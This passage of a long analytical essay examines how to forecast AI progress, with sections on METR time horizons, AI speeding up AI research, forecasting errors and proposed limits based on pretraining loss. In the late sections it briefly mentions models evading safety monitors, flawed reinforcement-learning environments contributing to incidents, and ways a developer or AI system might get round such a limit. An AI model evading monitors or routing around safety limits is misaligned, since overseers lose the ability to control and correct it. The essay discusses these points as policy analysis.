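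These tests support only part of premise 4. Most of the records have 15 or 20 yearly points and follow the cost of a single product, often a chemical from a book published in 1972. They are good evidence that a trend tends to last for another few years, but few are long enough to show what happens across several changes of approach, as an envelope forecast requires.

There are few other tests. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched three decades of research on extending technological trends and read 327 papers in full. Only 25 met their criteria, which required a clear description of the method and data and a check of the forecasts against data the forecaster had held back.

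### The trends that nobody charts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies. Because they were studying technologies that improve, they removed 13 whose records showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and American corn. But they judged improvement on the whole record, including the years their forecasts were meant to predict, so a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power.

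Although nuclear power was new, well funded and based on well-understood physics, the cost of its electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three, and for several decades experts' forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. The price of coal, by contrast, is about the same after inflation as it was in 1890, although the cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades before starting to rise around 1980. Airspeed has also stalled, with no new record since 1976.

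People rarely draw long envelopes for coal or nuclear power, because there would be little progress to show. Sood and colleagues quote Moore's 1995 remark that his law had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper. If people chart trends because they are straight, the straightness of those trends can't be evidence that trends last.

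To see how large this effect could be, imagine 100 fields in which each change of approach has a 70% chance of arriving in time to keep the trend going. After four changes, about 24 fields will still be on trend. A book about those 24 would describe 96 successful changes and no failures, and readers might conclude that a successor always arrives in time, even though the next one still has only a 70% chance of doing so.

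A long record is still useful evidence, because fields probably differ. Suppose instead that each change has a 95% chance of arriving on time in half of the fields, and a 45% chance in the other half. The average is again 70%. But a field where four changes have arrived on time is very likely to belong to the first group, and its fifth has about a 93% chance of doing so too. Kurzweil's chart is therefore good evidence about computing if some lasting feature of computing produced the earlier successors. It is much weaker evidence about technology in general, or about a new field such as AI that does not yet have as long a record.

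### Why a trend might outlive its approaches

The most convincing explanation for a lasting trend is that its causes don't depend on any particular approach. People want faster computers, whatever devices are inside them. As long as demand grows, companies spend more on improving the current approach, and when that gets harder, they have the money and a reason to look for another.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested a version of this idea, known as Wright's law. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If cumulative production grows exponentially, cost must also fall exponentially over time, with

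rate of cost change = ω × growth rate of cumulative production

where ω measures how strongly cost responds to production. In their data, transistor production grew by about 80% a year and the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, or 44% for each doubling of cumulative production. No one needs to assume a law of progress over time to explain this, because rising production is enough.

It also shows how the trend could end. If growth in transistor production dropped to 10% a year and ω stayed the same, the cost would eventually fall by only about 8% a year, even though engineers would be learning as much from each extra unit as before. A forecaster who had looked only at the past trend in cost would have had no warning of this slowdown.

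The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the example suggests. Across 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time, even though the production forecasts used the true future production figures. Production usually grew at a steady rate, so the two methods made nearly the same predictions, and the data couldn't show which was right. Causation may also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues cite other work on technologies that improved substantially with little or no commercial production.

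Expectations can also sustain a trend. Sood and colleagues report Moore's suggestion that semiconductor firms invested heavily to reach the performance his law predicted before their competitors did. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double performance in two years has to plan for the same, and so do the companies that supply its machines. This would help explain why chips followed a schedule so closely. Such expectations work only while the goal is physically possible and the firms can afford it, so they do more to keep progress regular than to prolong it.

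A trend can also be smooth because it combines many small improvements. A two-year delay is obvious in a field that relies on one large breakthrough every five years, but if the field relies on 50 smaller improvements over the same period, some will be late and others early, and the total will hardly change. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in AI algorithms to many small improvements. If they are right, the AI trend is less fragile than a list of three or four famous breakthroughs implies, although the small improvements may themselves depend on a large one, as most recent ones depend on the transformer.

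The strongest reason to doubt that successive curves add up to a lasting trend is that money and demand can't create a technological opportunity where none exists. Ayres argues that if the chance of a successful innovation depended only on research spending, as some economic models assume, technological progress would be much smoother than it is. In his view, opportunities open when an advance elsewhere removes a barrier. For example, seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, knew that ships needed an accurate clock to find their position and that a pendulum would not work at sea. The solution was a spring-driven clock, but good enough spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed a new process in the 1740s.

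Ayres's other examples show that effort still matters. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who worked in Boston and Chicago, filed documents for the telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Ayres takes such coincidences as a sign that many people were racing to use the same opportunity. When enough people are searching, an opportunity is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. More searchers would probably have produced the telephone sooner, but more clockmakers would have done little for navigation until someone improved the steel.

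Effort and demand in AI have grown rapidly for a decade, and that kind of support could keep the trend going from one approach to the next. This is a better argument for premise 4 than the straightness of the line. It also means forecasters have to predict investment, sales and the number of researchers, none of which can grow exponentially forever. If spending growth has to slow before the envelope passes the present approach's ceiling, extending the old trend line will give too early a date for passing it, even if a successor exists.

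## Dating the arrival of the next approach

Suppose all four premises hold for AI: the present approach has a ceiling, someone has located it, a distinct successor would come next, and the best performance stays on its trend. A simple and sound calculation then gives a date for the successor's arrival, though that date is easy to misread.

### From a ceiling to a date

As in the earlier aircraft speed calculation, the time left before the ceiling is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. METR's November 2026 figures are a horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a ceiling of 100 hours in about 7 months (1.9 doublings) and a ceiling of 1,000 hours in about 19 months (5.2 doublings).

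| Supposed ceiling (hours) | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| 1,000 | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| 10,000 | June 2029 | November 2031 |

A tenfold error in the ceiling equals 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date by a year at the current pace and by nearly two years at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster trend, plots a scenario in which growth returns to that slower pace by the end of 2026. METR's latest figures show no sign of this, but a forecaster looking several years ahead can't rule it out.

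Logarithms make the method fairly forgiving, but for a ceiling of 100 hours, a year is longer than the whole wait.

As with aircraft, the successor would have to take the lead before the date in the table for the trend to continue. If the present approach followed a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 100 hours, it would reach only about 58 hours by June 2027, when the trend reaches 100.

### Why the date is only a deadline

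The calculation shows that if time horizons are still on trend in June 2027, and the present approach can't exceed 100 hours, then another approach has exceeded 100 hours by then. It gives no reason to think that anyone will find such an approach.

The reasoning is therefore circular when people use it to predict a successor. They assume the trend will continue, infer that it can continue only if a successor arrives, and conclude that one will.

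Dating a successor from the trend gives odd results when the trend steepens. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. From the same starting horizon, that would also cut the time until each projected date by about a fifth, although no researcher had come any closer to a new method. An earlier deadline makes it harder for a successor to arrive in time.

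To turn the deadline into a forecast, one needs a reason to expect a successor that doesn't come from extending the line.

### Trends that last as long again

One option is Alexander's default rule that a trend with unknown causes will last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates it in Astral Codex Ten with two geysers. A visitor would be astonished to see a geyser erupt in the next hour if a sign says it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but an eruption within the hour is quite likely if the sign says ten minutes ago.

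The rule follows from assuming that nothing is special about the present moment. Suppose a trend has lasted a years so far. The fraction of its total life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least s more years only if that fraction is no more than a / (a + s), so

P(at least s more years) = a / (a + s)

If the current era of AI dates from 2019, a is seven years, which gives Alexander's 22% chance of a change within two years.

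Setting s equal to a gives a probability of one half, so the median remaining life is seven years. Alexander also calls this what we should expect "on average", but the mean is infinite because the chance of lasting s more years falls too slowly as s grows. The 95% interval for the remaining life runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

The answer also depends on when one thinks the trend began:

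| Start of the trend | Age in December 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, April 2024 | 32 months | 43% |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, February 2026 | 10 months | 71% |

Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up, so the current trend probably began in 2024, when progress on the index nearly doubled in speed. A high chance of change also doesn't imply a high chance of a plateau, since the last two changes in the table were both for the better.

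This rule can't reliably be combined with the deadlines to date a successor's arrival, because it is meant for people who know nothing about what drives the trend. With Alexander's start date, the rule gives the trend a 92% chance of lasting until June 2027. Even if the ceiling really is 100 hours, that doesn't mean a successor has a 92% chance of arriving by then, since anyone who knows that the present approach will stop at 100 hours already knows a great deal about what drives the trend.

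### Counting past arrivals

A forecaster can instead ignore the trend and count how often new approaches have appeared. In the 14 years since AlexNet, three have arguably appeared: the transformer, large-scale pretraining and reasoning training. That gives an average wait of 14/3, or about 4.7 years.

Suppose arrivals are independent of each other and equally likely at any time, which makes their number follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one arrival within t years is then

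1 − e^(−t / w)

where w is the average wait. With w at 4.7 years, the chance within two years is 35%.

Three events are too few to estimate w well. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 23 years, because a true average of 23 years would give a 2.5% chance of three or more arrivals in 14 years, and a true average of 1.6 years would give a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Across that range, the chance of an arrival within two years varies from 8% to 71%.

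Here is what each method implies about meeting the two deadlines:

| Method | By June 2027 (ceiling of 100 hours) | By June 2028 (ceiling of 1,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2019 lasts as long again | 92% | 82% |
| Average wait of 1.6 years | 30% | 62% |
| Average wait of 4.7 years | 11% | 28% |
| Average wait of 23 years | 2% | 7% |

The two methods also differ in how a later deadline changes the chance that a successor arrives in time. The chance falls under Alexander's rule, because the trend has more time to break, but rises under a constant arrival rate, because researchers have longer to look.

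A serious weakness of the constant rate is that it treats discoveries as unrelated to need. If progress stalled at 100 hours, companies would move people and chips from improving the present approach to looking for another. The rate should then rise, unless the stall also drove away investors. It may already have risen because many more people work on AI than in 2012, but three arrivals are too few to tell.

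The number of arrivals depends on what counts as one. The transformer is the only one of the three that replaced a major part of what came before, while the other two built on existing methods. Counting only replacements gives one arrival in 14 years, with a 95% interval for the average wait of 2.5 to about 550 years. Counting every useful change to a training recipe would give an average wait of weeks. Both estimates are valid, but only the first is relevant if additions to existing methods can't raise the ceiling.

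### Methods that already work on a small scale

New approaches usually have precursors, so forecasters can look for techniques that already work in a limited setting. Reasoning training is a good test of this method because its central idea was public long before anyone used it to produce a leading model.

In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that a large language model does much better on word problems if its prompt includes examples worked out step by step. On one set of school mathematics problems, this *chain-of-thought prompting* raised the accuracy of Google's largest model from 18% to 57% without any extra training. Two months later, another team trained a model on its own written solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, 32 months after the first result.

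Someone watching for early signs in 2022 could therefore have found the right one, but recognising it would have been harder. Chain-of-thought prompting looked like a trick for getting better answers out of existing models, and for two years that was mostly how people used it. It also failed the obvious small-scale test, because written steps did little or nothing except in very large models. The method was cheap to try only for someone who already had one of the largest models.

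Other methods looked more like successors. In late 2023 researchers reported that state-space models, which do without the transformer's central component, matched transformers of similar size in small training runs. A forecaster might well have picked them as the next approach, but the leading models were still transformers when o1-preview came out.

The transformer has a similar history. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recounts that many researchers had identified the value of attention, the transformer's central component, before the 2017 transformer paper. Attention lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of a text. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

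Attention first appeared in a translation system in September 2014, 33 months before the transformer. Reasoning training took almost as long to follow chain-of-thought prompting, so a forecaster in 2022 who expected the same 33-month delay would have predicted a new approach in October 2024, one month late. That accuracy is mostly luck, since I chose both cases because they succeeded, and most methods that looked promising in 2014 or 2022 never took the lead.

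Even so, if a successor needs about 32 months to go from a first result to the lead, one that takes over in June 2027 would have had its first result in October 2024, and one that takes over in June 2028 would have had it in October 2025. Anyone who expects a ceiling of 100 hours and an unbroken trend should therefore be able to name some candidates. If they can't, they have to assume that a company is keeping the method secret or that the delay has become much shorter. Both are possible, since the leading companies publish less than they did in 2022 and now use AI systems for some of their research.

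### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that the company's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) traces the factor of two to Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain than that interval suggests, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

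Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models make it hard to believe progress jumped only once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that. METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration isn't real.

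The jump at Mythos might have more ordinary explanations. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had lagged on the index and might just have caught up. It might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. METR's team saw the internal figures and rejected the compute explanation, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

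Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which hasn't accelerated, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase. If compute used to supply a third of progress and algorithms two-thirds, then for the total to double, algorithms must now supply five-thirds of the old total, or 2.5 times their previous contribution. If compute used to supply half, the factor is 3. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

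If labour matters as much to algorithmic research as computing power for experiments, quadrupling labour only doubles the rate of progress. Labour therefore has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so progressing 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times because good ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

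That agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation depends on the factor of two it starts from. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and considered even that speed-up in labour very unlikely at Anthropic.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several extend a recent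 trend, so the problems with trend lines apply to those too.

### Faster progress and more frequent successors

None of this directly measures how often new approaches arrive. Scores on Anthropic's index rise both when people refine an existing method and when they invent a new one, and METR's finding concerns well-defined tasks.

The distinction matters because faster refinement also means reaching the ceiling sooner. Suppose the ceiling is 100 hours and the average wait for a new approach is 4.7 years. If horizons double every seven months, researchers have 13 months to find a successor and a 21% chance of doing so. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they have only 7 months, and their chance drops to 11% if new approaches arrive no more often than before. If new approaches arrive twice as often, the chance is 22%, about the same as at the slower pace. AI assistance therefore helps the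 trend continue past a ceiling only if it speeds up the search for successors more than it speeds up refinement of the current approach.

Patel gives a reason to think AI might help find the next approach. Current systems are good at trying many combinations and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and in his account the transformer could have been found that way. Developers also don't need to know why a method works, only whether it trains better models, which a computer can test. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

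Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. His reply is strong for problems that are already stated, as that one was, but weaker for a change like reasoning training, where much of the achievement was recognizing that a prompting trick deserved a large share of a company's chips.

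Computing power could limit the search as well. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only the largest models, and if the next approach is like that, each serious test will need a lot of computing power. If labour and computing power are equally important, ten times the labour would make discovery about 3.2 times as fast and cut the average wait from 4.7 years to about 1.5. If labour counts for only a quarter, discovery would be about 1.8 times as fast and the average wait would be about 2.6 years.

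Lorica reports OpenAI's remark that 2027 could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Such advances might raise the current approach's ceiling or help developers reach it sooner. They would count as the next approach only if the new methods were so different that people stopped regarding them as pretraining.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

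The largest disagreement is about what happens after the first speed-up. Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound very quickly, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published six weeks before METR's assessment, reaches the opposite conclusion. Naam accepts that AI helps to improve itself but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement leads to another at least as large. At a fifth to a tenth of that strength, an initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 1% to 2%, then to a fraction of a per cent, for a total of between 11% and 12.5%.

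METR's assessment counts against his claim that there are no signs of acceleration, but it doesn't refute the rest of his case. AI can double the speed of research without that speedup causing further speedups, much as a better microscope can speed up biology without speeding up the design of microscopes. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

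Cotra and Naam both think that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to keep improving just to maintain the new pace. They disagree about whether it will improve fast enough. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

If Naam is right, the earlier estimates of when a successor will arrive are still usable after a correction. AI assistance might cut the average wait from 4.7 years to two or three, with the same enormous uncertainty. If the compounding Cotra describes happens, a rate estimated from 2012 to 2026 and a doubling time measured in November would both be almost useless for forecasting 2027.

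## What follows from placing the ceiling too low or too high

Forecasts this uncertain will often be wrong, and the direction of the error matters to anyone who acts on them. A single new result can show that a ceiling was too low by passing it. It is harder to show that a forecaster set the ceiling too high or left it out, because when progress stops short of the forecast, the forecaster can keep saying it is merely late.

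### Ceilings placed too low

Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a chart by A. E. Hoekstra, describes how the International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power in its yearly world energy outlook. The agency saw that a lot of solar power had been installed the year before and expected yearly installations to level off, but they kept growing. In 2010, its central scenario had solar capacity reaching about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

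An agency can repeat this mistake for years because a flat forecast isn't far off at first. If installations grow by 30% a year, they are 30% above a flat forecast after one year but 3.7 times as high after five. A forecaster who resets the forecast to the latest figure each year, and checks only the year ahead, never sees the larger error. In its defence, the IEA says its scenarios show where existing policies lead and are not predictions, though many people have used them as predictions.

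Forecasts of falling birth rates can misjudge a floor, much as growth forecasts can misjudge a ceiling. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling rates would soon level off, but in many countries they kept falling. As late as 2008, its main projection assumed that fertility in all countries would eventually converge on 1.85 children per woman. South Korea's fertility rate was then about 1.2, and it fell to 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly.

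The best recent record of AI forecasting comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
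|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
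| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low, but most people's were lower still, so the typical error was larger than the errors in the first two rows. His forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, however, may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

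Few of these people had a particular ceiling in mind. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but his forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued. He also misread percentages. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as one from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid even while scores are low.

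### Ceilings placed too high or left out

In 2000, processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, looked very likely to keep growing at its past rate, but growth slowed sharply over the next decade. Intel sold a 33 MHz desktop chip in 1990 and a 1.5 GHz one in late 2000, a doubling about every two years. Ten more years at that pace would have brought chips of nearly 60 GHz. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 GHz, but it cancelled a 4 GHz version in October 2004, and desktop chips still ran below 4 GHz in 2010.

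The cause was heat. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage as they made transistors smaller, which kept faster chips from getting much hotter. By about 2005 they could hardly lower it further, because very small transistors leak current. Intel's Patrick Gelsinger had warned in 2001 that, if the trend continued, chips would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor.

The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Total computing power therefore kept growing, and a forecaster could have predicted that correctly while being badly wrong about clock speed. But programmers who had counted on faster chips to speed up their existing software had to rewrite it to run on several processors at once.

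Expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s, reached a different kind of limit. Programmers interviewed specialists and encoded their knowledge as rules. The best-known system, XCON, saved Digital Equipment Corporation tens of millions of dollars a year by choosing the components for customers' orders. Many people inferred that more rules would produce broader intelligence. In 1982 Japan's government began its ten-year Fifth Generation project, which spent about 50 billion yen but did not produce the machines its founders had described, which would converse and reason. The market for computers built specially to run expert systems collapsed in 1987.

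XCON eventually had about 10,000 rules, and its engineers had to revise many of them whenever the company changed its products. That burden was hard to see in a system with a few hundred rules. The early successes came from narrow problems with few, stable rules, so they were weak evidence of how far the approach could go.

### Whether the record shows a bias

AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, gives the impression that forecasters expect too much, whereas Todd and Astral Codex Ten give the impression that they nearly always expect too little. By August 2026 the website had settled five of its 12 predictions, and only one had come true. That prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become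 smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

The two records can both be right, because famous people's bold predictions become well known partly for being extreme, while Todd mostly scored ordinary numerical forecasts. He also found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and advised reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". The website's yes-or-no verdicts hide the difference between late and wrong, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

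Todd's results also amount to few independent cases, because nearly all of them cover the same 18 months, in which AI stayed on its faster trend. If progress had slowed to its earlier pace, most of the same forecasters would have looked accurate or too optimistic.

The forecasting stories people retell are also a poor sample. The UN's birth-rate projections are notorious, but few people mention that in 1958 it projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, which was within a few per cent of the true figure. Forecasts that set the ceiling too high may be underrepresented, because when a technology fades away there is no single day on which the forecast fails.

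Studies that choose their technologies by a rule are better evidence. Wagenvoort forecasts solar power from the growth patterns of 120 past technologies and gets a median above nearly all the scenarios in the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel. But the same method forecasts about 5 petawatt-hours of wind power a year in 2050 (90% range 4 to 17), which is below many of the panel's scenarios. If both forecasts are right, energy modellers have been too cautious about solar and too hopeful about wind.

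Whether a forecast is too low or too high seems to depend mostly on the method. S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the ceiling too low, as Wagenvoort's simulations showed. In the cost records that Farmer and Lafond tested, extended trend lines had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but forecast slightly too much progress beyond that. A planner therefore needs to know which method produced a forecast before correcting it.

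### What each error costs

The usual harm from placing the ceiling too low is that safeguards come too late. Suppose models become dangerous in some respect at a time horizon of 200 hours and safeguards take a year to build. A planner who believes the ceiling is 100 hours does nothing until a model passes it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, 200 hours is then only 3.6 months away, and the safeguards will be more than eight months late. To be ready in time, the planner would have had to start when horizons were about 20 hours, a level that public models have already passed.

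Placing the ceiling too high wastes money and attention. Companies build data centres for customers who don't come, governments write rules for systems that don't exist, and researchers leave more useful problems. People who sounded the alarm may also be taken less seriously next time.

Placing the ceiling too low and placing it too high do different amounts of harm, so the same forecast can justify opposite decisions. If safeguards cost 1 unit and lacking them when they are needed does 20 units of harm, they are worth building whenever the chance of needing them is above 5%. An investor who puts 1 unit into a data centre and gets back 1.5 units only if the capability arrives needs a chance above 67%. At 50%, it makes sense to build the safeguards but not the data centre. This assumes that someone can estimate the harm, which for unprecedented dangers is often harder than estimating when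 the capability will arrive.

One way to limit the harm from either error is to make safeguards conditional on what models can do. In an "if-then commitment", a company might promise to tighten its security once a model can help with a certain kind of attack. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety, notes that 16 companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that conditional actions suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress. If the capability never arrives, the company never has to pay for the strictest measures. But it still has to prepare them early enough, and it needs accurate tests for the capability.

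Accurate tests are getting harder to find. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound. A test that a model fails can help establish that bound, but once the model passes almost all of it, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. A company that expected a low ceiling may have had no reason to prepare harder tests in time.

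### A limit on the current approach's measure

Regulators must choose which measure to limit, and a measure that suits one approach can fail to track progress made another way. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order has since been revoked, but California used the same threshold in its 2025 law on frontier AI. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Caputo had warned of this problem in 2025 and recommended more transparency, along with oversight at whatever technical bottlenecks the new methods create.

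Pretraining loss avoids part of the problem, because it falls both when algorithms improve and when developers use more computing power. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models well enough and had better tools for monitoring them, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki didn't propose a level or date for the first limit.

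Kaplan objected in December that such a limit would miss progress from reinforcement learning. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks loss can indicate the least a model can do but not the most, which is what a safety limit has to be based on.

Pachocki named this weakness himself and asked for other measurements too. Larsen and colleagues add that this makes a loss limit incomplete, but harmful only if the limit displaces something better. They still take the weakness seriously because they think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter systems without crossing the limit.

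Kaplan's stronger objection is that if the limit keeps companies from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, his evidence is that flaws in some of Anthropic's thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards) contributed to recent incidents.

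It is uncertain how much effort companies would move from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which they already have strong reasons to improve. If a company spends equally on the two, moving the whole pretraining budget would only double its spending on reinforcement learning. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the odds of success fourfold. At that rate, a doubling would raise them by about 23%. His estimate rests on very few points, and a company would move researchers as well as chips, so the real effect could be larger. But the calculation suggests that a shift in spending alone wouldn't make up for a long halt in pretraining.

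A company could also cheat, since Kaplan says that changes in training could make the loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such obvious tricks by reading the training code, and suggest that auditors could briefly retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities. Auditors would find it harder to judge a company that had an honest reason to change how its models predict text.

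Lorica notes that even an honest company would keep finding better training methods while it waited. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a two-year halt would leave a ninefold improvement ready to use when the limit ended. With the exponent of 0.15 from the invented scaling law above, this improvement would close 28% of the remaining gap to the floor in one step. Anyone who stole the improvement could use it sooner. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good, and they would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too.

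Kaplan wants to track models' capability after all training, their ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to have outside auditors inside the companies check the results. This would have caught o3. But a company can measure a finished model's capability only after building it, whereas a scaling law lets it estimate the loss before a training run begins. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, calls loss a natural measure for many kinds of limit. The two proposals are therefore more useful together, since loss gives an early warning and tests of the finished model check for what loss misses.

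### Better ways to fit and use curves

The most useful precaution is to test a forecasting method on past dates, as Epoch AI and Farmer and Lafond did, because a curve that fits the whole record well may still predict badly. The test should use only the figures available at the forecast date. METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 in 2026, for example, so a test of a forecast dated 2025 should not use the new figure. The test should also include technologies that stalled, or it will favour methods that never predict a stall.

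Since early data fit several shapes about equally well, giving each shape a weight is safer than choosing one. A forecaster might put 40% on no ceiling, 30% on a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and 15% each on 200 and 100 hours. Using the times in the earlier table on distant ceilings, the chance that models reach a horizon of 167 hours is then 70% within one year and 85% within two. The other 15% is the chance that the current approach never reaches it, which is why the forecaster can't simply average the four dates.

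Forecasters can use past accuracy to help set the weights, but they need evidence about causes, such as the supply of text or chips, to decide how much weight to give a near ceiling that hasn't yet affected the data. It also helps to include S-curves whose two halves differ. Growth in Wagenvoort's collection was consistently lopsided in this way, and a curve that allowed for it predicted held-out data better than the alternatives.

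When measurement errors grow with the level, as METR's do, curves should be fitted to logarithms. Otherwise the few largest values decide the result, which is part of what went wrong with the failed sigmoid forecast of 2026. Logarithms can help with benchmark scores too. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy from the training budget with a power law for its logarithm, which in its simplest form is

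−ln(accuracy) = A / C^a

where C is computing power and A and a are constants. With a fixed ratio of training text to model size, this extrapolated better than earlier methods. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the left side by 30%, accuracy rises from 10% to 20%, then 32%, then 45%. A forecaster who saw only the first step might expect either another doubling or another ten points, and both would be wrong.

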